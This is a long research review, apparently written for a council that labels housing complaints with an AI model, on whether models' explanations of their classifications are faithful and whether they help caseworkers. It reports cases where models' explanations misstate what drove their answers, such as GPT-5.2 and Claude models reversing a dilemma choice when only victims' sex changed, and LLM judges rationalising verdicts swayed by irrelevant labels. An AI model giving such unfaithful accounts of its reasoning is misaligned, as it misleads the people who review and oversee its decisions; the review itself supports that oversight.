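The smallest model in the study, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest score, and scores in the Qwen family rose steadily with size. The commercial models showed no such trend, and letting them reason for longer made little difference. The highest score went to a small, freely available model, so the council could not get more faithful explanations simply by paying for a more powerful model. (The experiments date from January 2026, and the companies have released newer models since.)

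The subject mattered more than which of the better models was used. Averaged over all models, the NSG was 0.43 for diabetes and 0.06 for the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of the dilemmas made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −0.30. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 0.09 and 0.03. The study did not include a task like deciding which complaint is urgent. Such a task may have more in common with the dilemmas than with diabetes, because it means weighing one person's need against another's.

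The length of the explanation might matter too. Among the Qwen models, the explanations written for users averaged 135 words and helped predictors more than the raw reasoning, which averaged 722. The sentence about the elderly resident has 16 words, which is enough for one or two reasons but probably not for the conditions that would have changed the label.

A good NSG doesn't require correct labels: on the six tasks with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right only about 67% of the time.

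### Explanations that point the wrong way

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight ahead, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead. Its explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people who were not in the car's way. The researchers then put four women in the car and four men on the crossing. The same principle still favors continuing straight ahead, since it doesn't depend on the victims' sex, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the first case and also chose to swerve in the second.

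Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be due to chance. Chance is less likely because two models from different companies reversed in the same direction. Someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that sex played any role.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's answer after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and in 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. These figures include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so they do not measure how often an explanation turned a right prediction into a wrong one. A wrong prediction also does not always show that the explanation was false, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict. Repeated runs suggested that inconsistency was not the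 main problem. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG was 0.36 with the model's explanations, but it would have been 0.78 if a predictor had always known the model's most likely answer.

The researchers also checked whether models tended to hide the influence of sensitive characteristics. In the income task, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common. In the breast cancer task, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Models seem to have struggled mainly to explain how they used technical information. There were exceptions, such as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted one woman's income without mentioning her race or marital status, then changed its prediction when those details changed.

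### Whether models know something about themselves that others don't

An explanation could help a predictor even if it contained nothing specific to the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible explanation of why employees resign would mention pay and length of service. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

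GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been with the company for less than two years, and Sonnet 4.5's on her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. In a second case, where she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors got a model's second answer right when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

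In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations borrowed from other models, but by small margins. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 0.36 with the models' own explanations and 0.32 with borrowed ones. For Gemma 3, it was 0.35 and 0.33. Across the families, borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. So the predictors mostly learned why a capable model might give that answer, and only a little about the specific model in question.

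Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to *privileged access*, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. A weaker interpretation also fits. Training may have led GPT-5.2 to treat length of service as important, so that it uses that feature when it answers and names it when it explains, without access to any record of how it reached the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested privileged access more directly and found no evidence of it. They trained a small Qwen model on records of how edits to a prompt had changed its own behaviour, and trained a small Llama model on the same records. Both models then predicted how new edits would affect the Qwen model. Qwen should have predicted more accurately if it had inside information about itself, but Llama did equally well. The result was the same when the models swapped roles.

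These findings are compatible because the outside explainers knew different amounts about the model. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, each borrowed explanation came from another model that was explaining its own answer and knew nothing about the model it stood in for. In the other study, the outsider had learned how the model behaves. A self-explanation may well contain some information specific to the model, but an observer who studies enough of the model's past decisions might learn the same things. The evidence for this second point comes from two small models that made yes/no predictions rather than writing explanations, and Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier results with planted hints as mixed. If the point holds more widely, an auditor with a few hundred of the council's labelled complaints could explain the model's habits about as well as the model can.

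Tools that read a model's internal activity also have not settled whether its explanation reports what produced the label. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of these tools to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to predict how edits would affect other models. It did no better than when it had only the transcript. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never detected that one had caused the other.

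### Whether people can extract the information

All five predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues were language models, so the gain shows that the explanations contain useful information but doesn't show that a caseworker could find and apply it. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points and the other three gained 11 to 12, mainly because the stronger models already predicted better without help.

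Hong and Roth did test people, who became much more confident after seeing explanations but only slightly more accurate. Their 28 volunteers worked on altered versions of 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. This is a gain of about 0.05 on Mayne and colleagues' formula. The volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always saw the explanations second, so rethinking the question may account for some of both increases.

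The same study used language models as judges, and their accuracy rose by 15 to 32 points on average. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the model judges worked on a larger set of explanations and first decided whether any prediction was possible. But on the questions that people had answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that people would benefit as much.

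Hong and Roth also asked the volunteers to write down their reasons, which gives some idea of when explanations helped. Volunteers did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also covered the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Explanations were less useful when the altered question changed a condition they had not mentioned, and sometimes they misled volunteers. One explanation had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers. The researchers give this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer.

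This suggests a better way to write the council's explanation field. "Which puts her health at risk" could apply to almost any urgent complaint. With "No heating for more than 24 hours and a resident over 75", a caseworker would know what to expect when the next complaint comes from a 40-year-old, and could much more easily prove the explanation wrong.

### Asking for the smallest edit that would change the label

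A model can also explain a label by showing what would have changed it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this in three stages. The model labels a text, rewrites it as little as possible to change the label, and then labels the rewritten text. If the label changes, the model has identified something that affects its decision. For the heating complaint, it might replace "since Friday" with "for an hour". If it still answered "urgent", its explanation would have been wrong about what changes the label.

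The researchers tried this with ten models, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model had to judge how one relates to the other. Larger models succeeded far more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues also found that very small models explain themselves badly, but in their results size stopped helping beyond a modest level.

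Success in this test is only limited evidence of self-knowledge. Anyone who speaks English can turn a positive film review into a negative one by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", and almost any model will then change its label. Larger models may simply be better at writing and at judging what such labels usually depend on. Failure is more informative because it shows that the model could not predict its own response to a text it had just written.

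In one variation, Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important. But they also changed the label less often, so the explanations looked more human and less faithful to what had produced the label.

### Comparing the explanation with measured influence

For records with separate features, such as a loan application, researchers can measure how much each feature contributed to the label and compare the result with the model's explanation. A common method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which is based on a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds features to the calculation one at a time and credits each with the change that results. Because the credit depends on the order in which features are added, SHAP averages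 over different orders.

Suppose the probability of "urgent" is 20% when the model is given neither the resident's age nor how long the heating has been off. It is 40% with the age alone, 70% with the heating alone, and 93% with both. Adding the age first raises the probability by 20 percentage points, and then adding the heating raises it by another 53. In the opposite order, the heating adds 50 points and the age adds 23. Averaged over both orders, the age contributes 21.5 points and the heating 51.5, which add up to the full rise of 73. An explanation that named only the resident's age would omit the larger influence.

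The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer again at each step. Twenty-one features can be ordered in more than 50 billion billion ways, so researchers use a small random sample of the orders. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) estimate that even an efficient version needs about 440 runs of the model for one loan application. At that rate, 1,000 applications would need about 440,000 runs.

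Four small, freely available models estimated how likely companies were to go bankrupt, loans to be repaid and financial workers' licences to expire. The researchers also asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the outcome, and compared its answers with the SHAP results. Average agreement was low, ranging from 25% to 57%, where random guessing would give 33%. When the prompt also asked for a brief explanation, agreement rose slightly for all four models.

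AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on what the feature names suggest. "Profit" sounds like good news, however the model uses the figure. Similarly, a model may mention "elderly" when explaining its label for a complaint because the word sounds like a reason for urgency, whether or not it affected the label.

However, the researchers asked what effect a feature has in general, not why a particular application got its result, and the council's records contain explanations of the second kind. A loan officer might also be better at explaining one decision than at describing her habits across 250 applications. The models were also small and, on average, barely beat chance on two of the three tasks. The study is a good reason not to ask a small model for a list of the factors it generally uses, but it is weaker evidence about a larger model's account of a single complaint.

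### What explanations of wrong labels cite

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations of right and wrong labels. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sorted film reviews, news articles and short encyclopaedia-style descriptions into categories, and explained each choice. Patil also trained simple classifiers that give every word a weight for or against each category, and used them to list the words in each text that supported a category and those that contradicted it.

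For news articles, explanations of correct labels included 53% of the strongest supporting words and 15% of the strongest contradicting ones. Explanations of wrong labels included fewer of the supporting words (47%) and more of the contradicting ones (25%). The other two datasets showed the same pattern. It was clearest for the encyclopaedia-style descriptions, where explanations included 52% of the supporting words when the label was correct and 30% when it was wrong.

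When the label is wrong, the explanation may still accurately report what misled the model, even though this result seems to show that explanations become less reliable. Patil ranked words by their weight for the category that the simple classifier chose. Suppose the simple classifier correctly files an article about a football club's share price under "Business", but DeepSeek-R1 files it under "Sports". DeepSeek-R1's explanation would probably mention "club" and "striker". Both words would count as contradicting evidence because they point away from "Business", but they may be what misled the model, in which case the explanation would accurately report why it chose the wrong label.

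Patil checked whether such words influence DeepSeek-R1. Removing contradicting words from the news articles raised its accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words. Removing supporting words lowered it only slightly, to 84.8%. So the words had some effect on the labels. But the simple classifiers are separate from DeepSeek-R1 and, as Patil acknowledges, agreement with them does not show what happened inside the model.

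### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the models and tasks. AlMarri and colleagues tested four small models on financial figures, while Mayne and colleagues included some of the strongest models available in January 2026 and used short descriptions in plain English. The choice of cases also matters. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that nobody expected, which an explanation based on common sense is likely to get wrong. Mayne and colleagues mostly used ordinary records, where such an explanation is more likely to be right.

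The rest comes from the tests themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test relies on a substitute with its own assumptions. Each substitute can fail in both directions:

| Test | An unfaithful explanation can pass if | A faithful explanation can fail if |
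|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The model reports hints but misreports other influences | The answer changed by chance, not because of the hint |
| Predicting related cases | It gives sensible reasons that most models share | The predictor misreads it, or the model answers inconsistently |
| Smallest edit | The rewrite is so obvious that any model would change its label | It changes the right feature, but not by enough |
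| SHAP | The model guesses the influential features from their names | Features work in combination, and the averages hide this |
| Simple word-based classifier | It cites typical words that the model did not use | The model relied on meaning that no single word carries |

The council would learn most from testing its own complaints. Staff could take 100 explanations that name a specific fact, delete that fact from each complaint, and check whether the label changes. Repeated runs and a reworded version of each complaint would serve as controls. Every prompt should still ask for an explanation, since Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for one may influence the decision itself. If the label usually changes, caseworkers have some reason to treat the explanation as a guide to the model's behaviour. If it usually stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because another fact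 may have been enough to produce the label by itself.

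## How the order and format of the fields affect the answer

In the council's record, the label comes before the explanation, so the model has already output "urgent" by the time it writes about the elderly resident. The visible explanation cannot have influenced the label and can only justify it. A small change to the prompt would reverse the order:

| Position | Label first | Explanation first |
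|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | An elderly resident has been without heating for several days, which puts her health at risk. |
| 2 | An elderly resident has been without heating for several days, which puts her health at risk. | Urgent |
| 3 | 90% | 90% |

When the explanation comes first, the sentence about the resident is part of the input the model uses to generate the label. If the model had written "The fault affects a single property" instead, "not urgent" would probably have been more likely. So the explanation may have influenced the label, but the order doesn't prove that it did. The complaint alone may have made "urgent" the likely label, and the model may then have generated an explanation to match. Staff could test this by keeping the complaint, substituting a different explanation and checking whether the label changes.

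An explanation given after the answer can still be true. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the models answered before explaining, yet their explanations made the models easier to predict.

Putting the explanation before the label probably changes little with reasoning models, because they work through the case in hidden text and have usually reached a conclusion before they fill in either field. For the heating complaint, the hidden text might cover the resident's age and whether she has another heater, and end with the conclusion that the case is urgent. Even if the label is the first field, it then follows a page of reasoning that the caseworker doesn't see. The explanation field is a second account, which may summarise the hidden text or leave out the deciding factor. The council could compare the two only if the provider releases the hidden text and the council stores it.

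### Explaining before or after the label

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on questions about images. It gave them identical instructions and changed only whether the answer or the explanation came first. In one task, the models decided whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The score for contradictions combines how many the model found with how often it was right when it reported one. A Qwen model scored 79 out of 100 with the explanation first and 52 with the answer first. The other model, LLaVA, did better with the answer first, scoring 76, compared with 62 when the explanation came first.

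Another task shows why an overall accuracy figure can hide the effect of order. The models had to match a caption to one of two images:

| Qwen model, correct answers | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Caption belongs to the first image | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Caption belongs to the second image | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

The order of the fields barely affected average accuracy, but when the answer came first, the model chose the second image much more often than the first. A council that reversed its fields could similarly have as many errors as before, but more missed emergencies and fewer false alarms. Staff should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

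Liang and colleagues also treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness, arguing that an explanation that reflects the real reasoning should lead to the same answer wherever it is placed. This is a weak test, because a model can give the same answer in both orders regardless of its explanations. When the caption belonged to the second image, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always chose the first image. Disagreement is ambiguous too, since it may mean that an explanation written first did influence the answer.

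Leaving out the explanation can also affect the label. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers. The grading models normally wrote a detailed explanation and then a verdict. When told to give only the verdict, they became less consistent on both easy and hard material. This supports writing something before the label, although consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

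Some designers put the label first anyway. The judging system in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) returns a label and then a reason. When the system and a human rater both reject an item, another model compares their reasons, which helps the developers find cases where the system gave the right label for the wrong reason. The council could do the same with a sample of complaints that housing officers had labelled and explained.

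### The dispute over fixed formats

Software can process a model's answer more easily if it has a fixed format. The most common format is JSON, which gives every value a named field, such as "label" or "explanation". The council can request JSON in the prompt and also enforce it with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any token that would break the format.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a fixed format. dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair. Researchers have since measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, with conflicting results.

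In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy lost in formatted answers to the prompt's request for a format. They tested ten models with four formats on writing tasks and on problems in mathematics, science and logic. On the problems, six freely available models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and some did better.

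*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on school-level mathematics problems. Asking for JSON had little effect or improved scores, while enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 percentage points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on a third.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Suppose the model has finished reasoning about the heating complaint and gives "urgent" a probability of 60%, "not urgent" 25%, and other openings, such as "This complaint", 15%. Constrained decoding blocks the other openings and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.85, so "urgent" rises to about 71% and "not urgent" to about 29%. In general, the probability of the right answer after enforcement is

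**P(right answer, enforced) = P(right answer, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)**

where each Z is the share of probability that the permitted tokens had at that step. No Z exceeds 1, so the right answer can't become less likely, provided the format permits it. In one of their experiments, a second model extracted answers from finished reasoning, and enforcement raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points for all six models tested.

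The proof assumes the reasoning stays fixed, so it doesn't rule out losses when software enforces a format while the model is still reasoning. The studies also differ in how they score a correct answer in the wrong format. Nguyen and colleagues count it as an error, so enforcing a format can raise the score just by fixing the layout of answers that were already right. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers before scoring. The stricter scoring suits a council whose software would reject a badly formatted record, while the more lenient scoring suits one whose staff would read it anyway.

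### Leaving room to reason

The format matters most when it leaves the model nowhere to work out the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, hard mathematics problems under four conditions:

| Output | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON template | 34% | 852 |
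| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A *function call* is output that another program can run directly. When the researchers required a function call, the model filled in the required values without writing any reasoning first. The detailed template produced the longest output but far fewer correct answers than free text, so length alone doesn't explain the losses. The drop in correct answers with simple JSON was too small to rule out chance.

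Lee and colleagues also found that answers that were correct in free text most often became wrong in a fixed format when the formatted output was much shorter or much longer than the original. At the extremes, this happened more than 40% of the time. They didn't impose length limits, so this is only indirect evidence about an instruction such as "explain in one sentence". If the explanation comes first and the model has no hidden reasoning, such an instruction limits how much the model can work out before it chooses the label. If the label comes first, a short explanation can't have that effect, although the instruction might still influence the label.

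A record can also have every field filled in but contain no reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano answered 89% of mathematics problems correctly in free text but about 30% when software enforced XML, another structured format. It sometimes filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". This did not happen with JSON.

Separating the reasoning from the format recovered most of the losses in this study. Letting the model answer freely, then asking it to put the answer into the required format in a second request, significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but reduced it in 11. JSON and the other formats lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 5 to 11 points, but only without hidden reasoning.

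The names of the fields can also affect the answer. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that changing only these names raised accuracy on mathematics problems for some models and lowered it for others. The council should therefore test renaming "explanation" to "reasoning" as it would any other change to the prompt.

### Eleven prompts for moderating Reddit

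Deciding whether a complaint is urgent takes less step-by-step calculation than solving a mathematics problem, so the losses may be smaller. Content moderation is a closer comparison. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) asked models whether moderators should approve or remove comments on Reddit, a discussion site run largely by volunteers. They gave the models each community's description and rules, then compared the answers with the moderators' final decisions.

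Four freely available models were tested with eleven prompt templates. Some templates required only a decision, some an open-ended justification and some JSON. Others assigned the model a role or steered it towards one action. The JSON templates most often produced a single clear decision. With them, three of the four models also achieved their best macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights both decisions equally.

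The choice of template mattered less for larger models. Across templates, scores typically varied by about 0.07 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.03 for one with 32 billion, though the larger model was also from a newer generation. The templates differed in more than format, so the study can't show that JSON caused the better results. It does suggest that the council can request JSON for a two-way decision with little risk. Llama 70B still scored lower on cases where human moderators had disagreed with each other (0.51) than on those they had handled without dispute (0.61).

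### Rationalisation by models used as judges

A model that grades other models' work is also a classifier with an explanation field. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested whether such judges respond to irrelevant information and then justify the result. Five small models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and could prefer either summary or declare a tie. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

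The researchers then added source labels. One attributed summary A to a language model and summary B to an older type of program. In other conditions they swapped the labels, used a meaningless badge, or showed swapped labels first and corrected them afterwards. They also compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation. In the second, the prompt listed criteria such as accuracy and completeness. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes with quotations and no verdict, then scored the summaries using only those notes. These are the verdicts of one judge, Gemma 2 9B:

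| Procedure | No labels (A / B / tie) | A labelled as the language model's | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Evidence first | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts sharply under the first two procedures and hardly at all under the third. The judge still preferred A after the labels were swapped, so it was not simply favouring whatever carried the "language model" label. It is less clear how the labels did affect its decisions.

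When the researchers corrected swapped labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts, but only 5% to 22% of verdicts based on evidence written first. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The explanations echoed the padding, for example by treating length as "detail", for 30% to 55% of direct verdicts, 48% to 70% of verdicts with criteria, and 15% to 26% of verdicts with evidence written first. A caseworker could meet the same problem if a model favoured a long, confident complaint and explained that the case was "well documented".

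The study doesn't isolate the effect of order, because Proof-Before-Preference also splits the task into steps and forbids new evidence. The criteria procedure is supposed to put notes before the verdict, but in its printed prompt the verdict comes first. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and give no margins of error. Frequent ties were also correct for nearly identical texts, but the council needs a model that recognises real differences in urgency.

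### Effects on the score

The position of the confidence field can also affect the score. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), the model GPT-6 Luna rated the quality of explanations of why a system had refused a request. It rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 94% of the time when other questions came first in the prompt, including whether acting on the explanation would work, and 89% of the time without those questions. A confidence score written after an explanation may likewise depend on that explanation, so the same label could get a different score if the council moved the field.

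The order affects token probabilities too. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning written before the label tends to push the label's probability towards 0 or 1. Constrained decoding can also inflate the probability, as in the example above, where "urgent" rose from 60% to 71% without any new evidence. The probabilities are even harder to use if a complaint can have several labels, such as "heating" and "vulnerable resident". *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that models concentrate on one label at a time, so a second label can look improbable until the model has finished writing the first.

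The council should also ask for a score alongside the label. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) compared 16 prompt designs for each of four tasks and found that asking for numbers instead of labels made most models less accurate and less likely to follow instructions. The models tested are now old, but asking for both takes no extra work.

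### Choosing an order

For accuracy, a sensible starting point is to put the explanation first if the model has no hidden reasoning, and to allow more than one short sentence. The LLaVA results show that this can lower accuracy instead, so the council should test both orders on a few hundred complaints that staff have already labelled. With a reasoning model, the order of the visible fields probably matters less, and the council can choose whichever order its software handles more reliably.

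Splitting the task into two requests gives staff a better record to inspect. The first request asks the model to quote the passages that bear on urgency, without giving a label. The second supplies only those quotations and asks for the label. Nothing else in the complaint can then affect the label directly, and a caseworker can see exactly which passages the model was given. This is stricter than the printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference, which still includes the full texts. However, it doubles the number of requests, and the second request will lack any fact that the first step missed.

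Neither order guarantees that the explanation is complete, that it had any effect on the label, or that the label is right.

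## Do people judge a classification better when they read its explanation?

An explanation, such as that an elderly resident has been without heating for several days, might help a caseworker notice when a label is wrong, or it might just make her more willing to accept the label, right or wrong. To find out which happens, researchers show people an AI system's right and wrong answers, add explanations to some, and count how many of each kind people accept. The experiments mostly use quiz questions, puzzles and factual claims, because these have correct answers that nobody disputes. Few participants know much about the subject.

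### How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers. Some participants got multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and others got trivia questions. Both groups read each answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

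To measure discrimination, imagine picking one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The measure, known as AUC, is the probability that the right answer has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. These are the results for the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
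| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about their mistakes, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates of its accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average.

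The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and wording. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some explanations also included long reasons, some included short ones, and some had only the opening statement. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Participants trusted long explanations most, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the opening statement, which is no real difference. If the council lengthened its explanations from a sentence to a paragraph, caseworkers might trust the labels more without having any better reason to.

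Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" for a low probability. There, participants' estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A caseworker is in a stronger position, because she has only two labels to choose from and can ring the tenant.

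The models in this study are old and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the finding is about readers, and there is no obvious reason why people would notice the remaining mistakes more easily. Nobody in the first part of the study judged answers without an explanation, so it shows that ordinary explanations were a poor guide to mistakes, but not that people would have done better without them.

### More confidence without more accuracy

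In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose an answer before seeing the AI's, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised program.

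| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answer. The explanation made students more confident but didn't make their answers more accurate, even when the AI was wrong. In those cases, about 34% of their answers were correct both before and after the explanation. Because the explanation always came last, some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle a third time. With 27 participants, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

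In a follow-up with 100 students, each person got only one form of help, so the order in which people saw different forms could not affect the results. Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no reliable difference.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, argue that explanations written by language models work as "trust heuristics", cues that make readers feel confident without helping them decide. In their study, a program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP measured how much each input contributed to the forecast. A language model then turned these figures into a short text. Readers used the text for five tasks, such as estimating how far off the forecast was. The text raised their confidence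 but did not improve their accuracy on any task. A comparison with placebo text suggested that having any text to read raised confidence, regardless of its content. The explanations also made readers less likely to flag forecasts for unusual inputs, where the program was unreliable.

However, these readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two language models standing in for people. Turning a table of SHAP values into prose is meant to help people who can't read the table, but a language model can already read it, so the experiment could hardly have detected that benefit. The models also did badly at estimating the forecast's error. They chose the right one of four size ranges 41.7% of the time with all the figures and 39.2% with the text added. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48% of the time. The results are a good reason to run the same tests on people, but they are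 weak evidence about how a caseworker would react.

An explanation could also tell readers why the model is unsure instead of why it chose its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people who judged a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict was "true" or "false" and came with the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read what had raised or lowered the model's certainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

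| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. People who read about the model's uncertainty were slightly more cautious about both right and wrong verdicts, and some found these explanations contradictory. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this experiment as a chapter, distinguishes an explanation's *utility*, or whether it helps readers achieve their goal, from its plausibility and faithfulness. A council that asked staff whether they liked the explanation field would mostly learn how plausible they found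 the explanations.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

One reply to these results is that explanations help when they make a label quicker to check. Suppose a caseworker has a forty-page housing file with the label "not urgent", and reading it takes 30 minutes. If 15% of these labels are wrong and each mistake adds an hour of work later, reading the whole file would save her only 9 minutes of later work on average, so she accepts the label.

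Now suppose the explanation quotes the passage on page 12 that led to the label, and she can look it up in two minutes. This check won't catch every mistake, because page 30 may contain something the explanation omits. But even if it catches only half of them, it saves four and a half minutes for two minutes' work. An explanation such as "the case does not meet the threshold" doesn't save her any reading. It can only make her more comfortable about not reading the file. (If a mistake could leave someone in danger, she should of course read the whole file.)

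This argument helps explain some of the failures. A student checking a written description of a visual puzzle has to match every phrase to the shapes in the grid, which is nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that turning words back into a spatial picture may have been too demanding. They then tried a task where the explanation and the problem were both verbal. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of them right.

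| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

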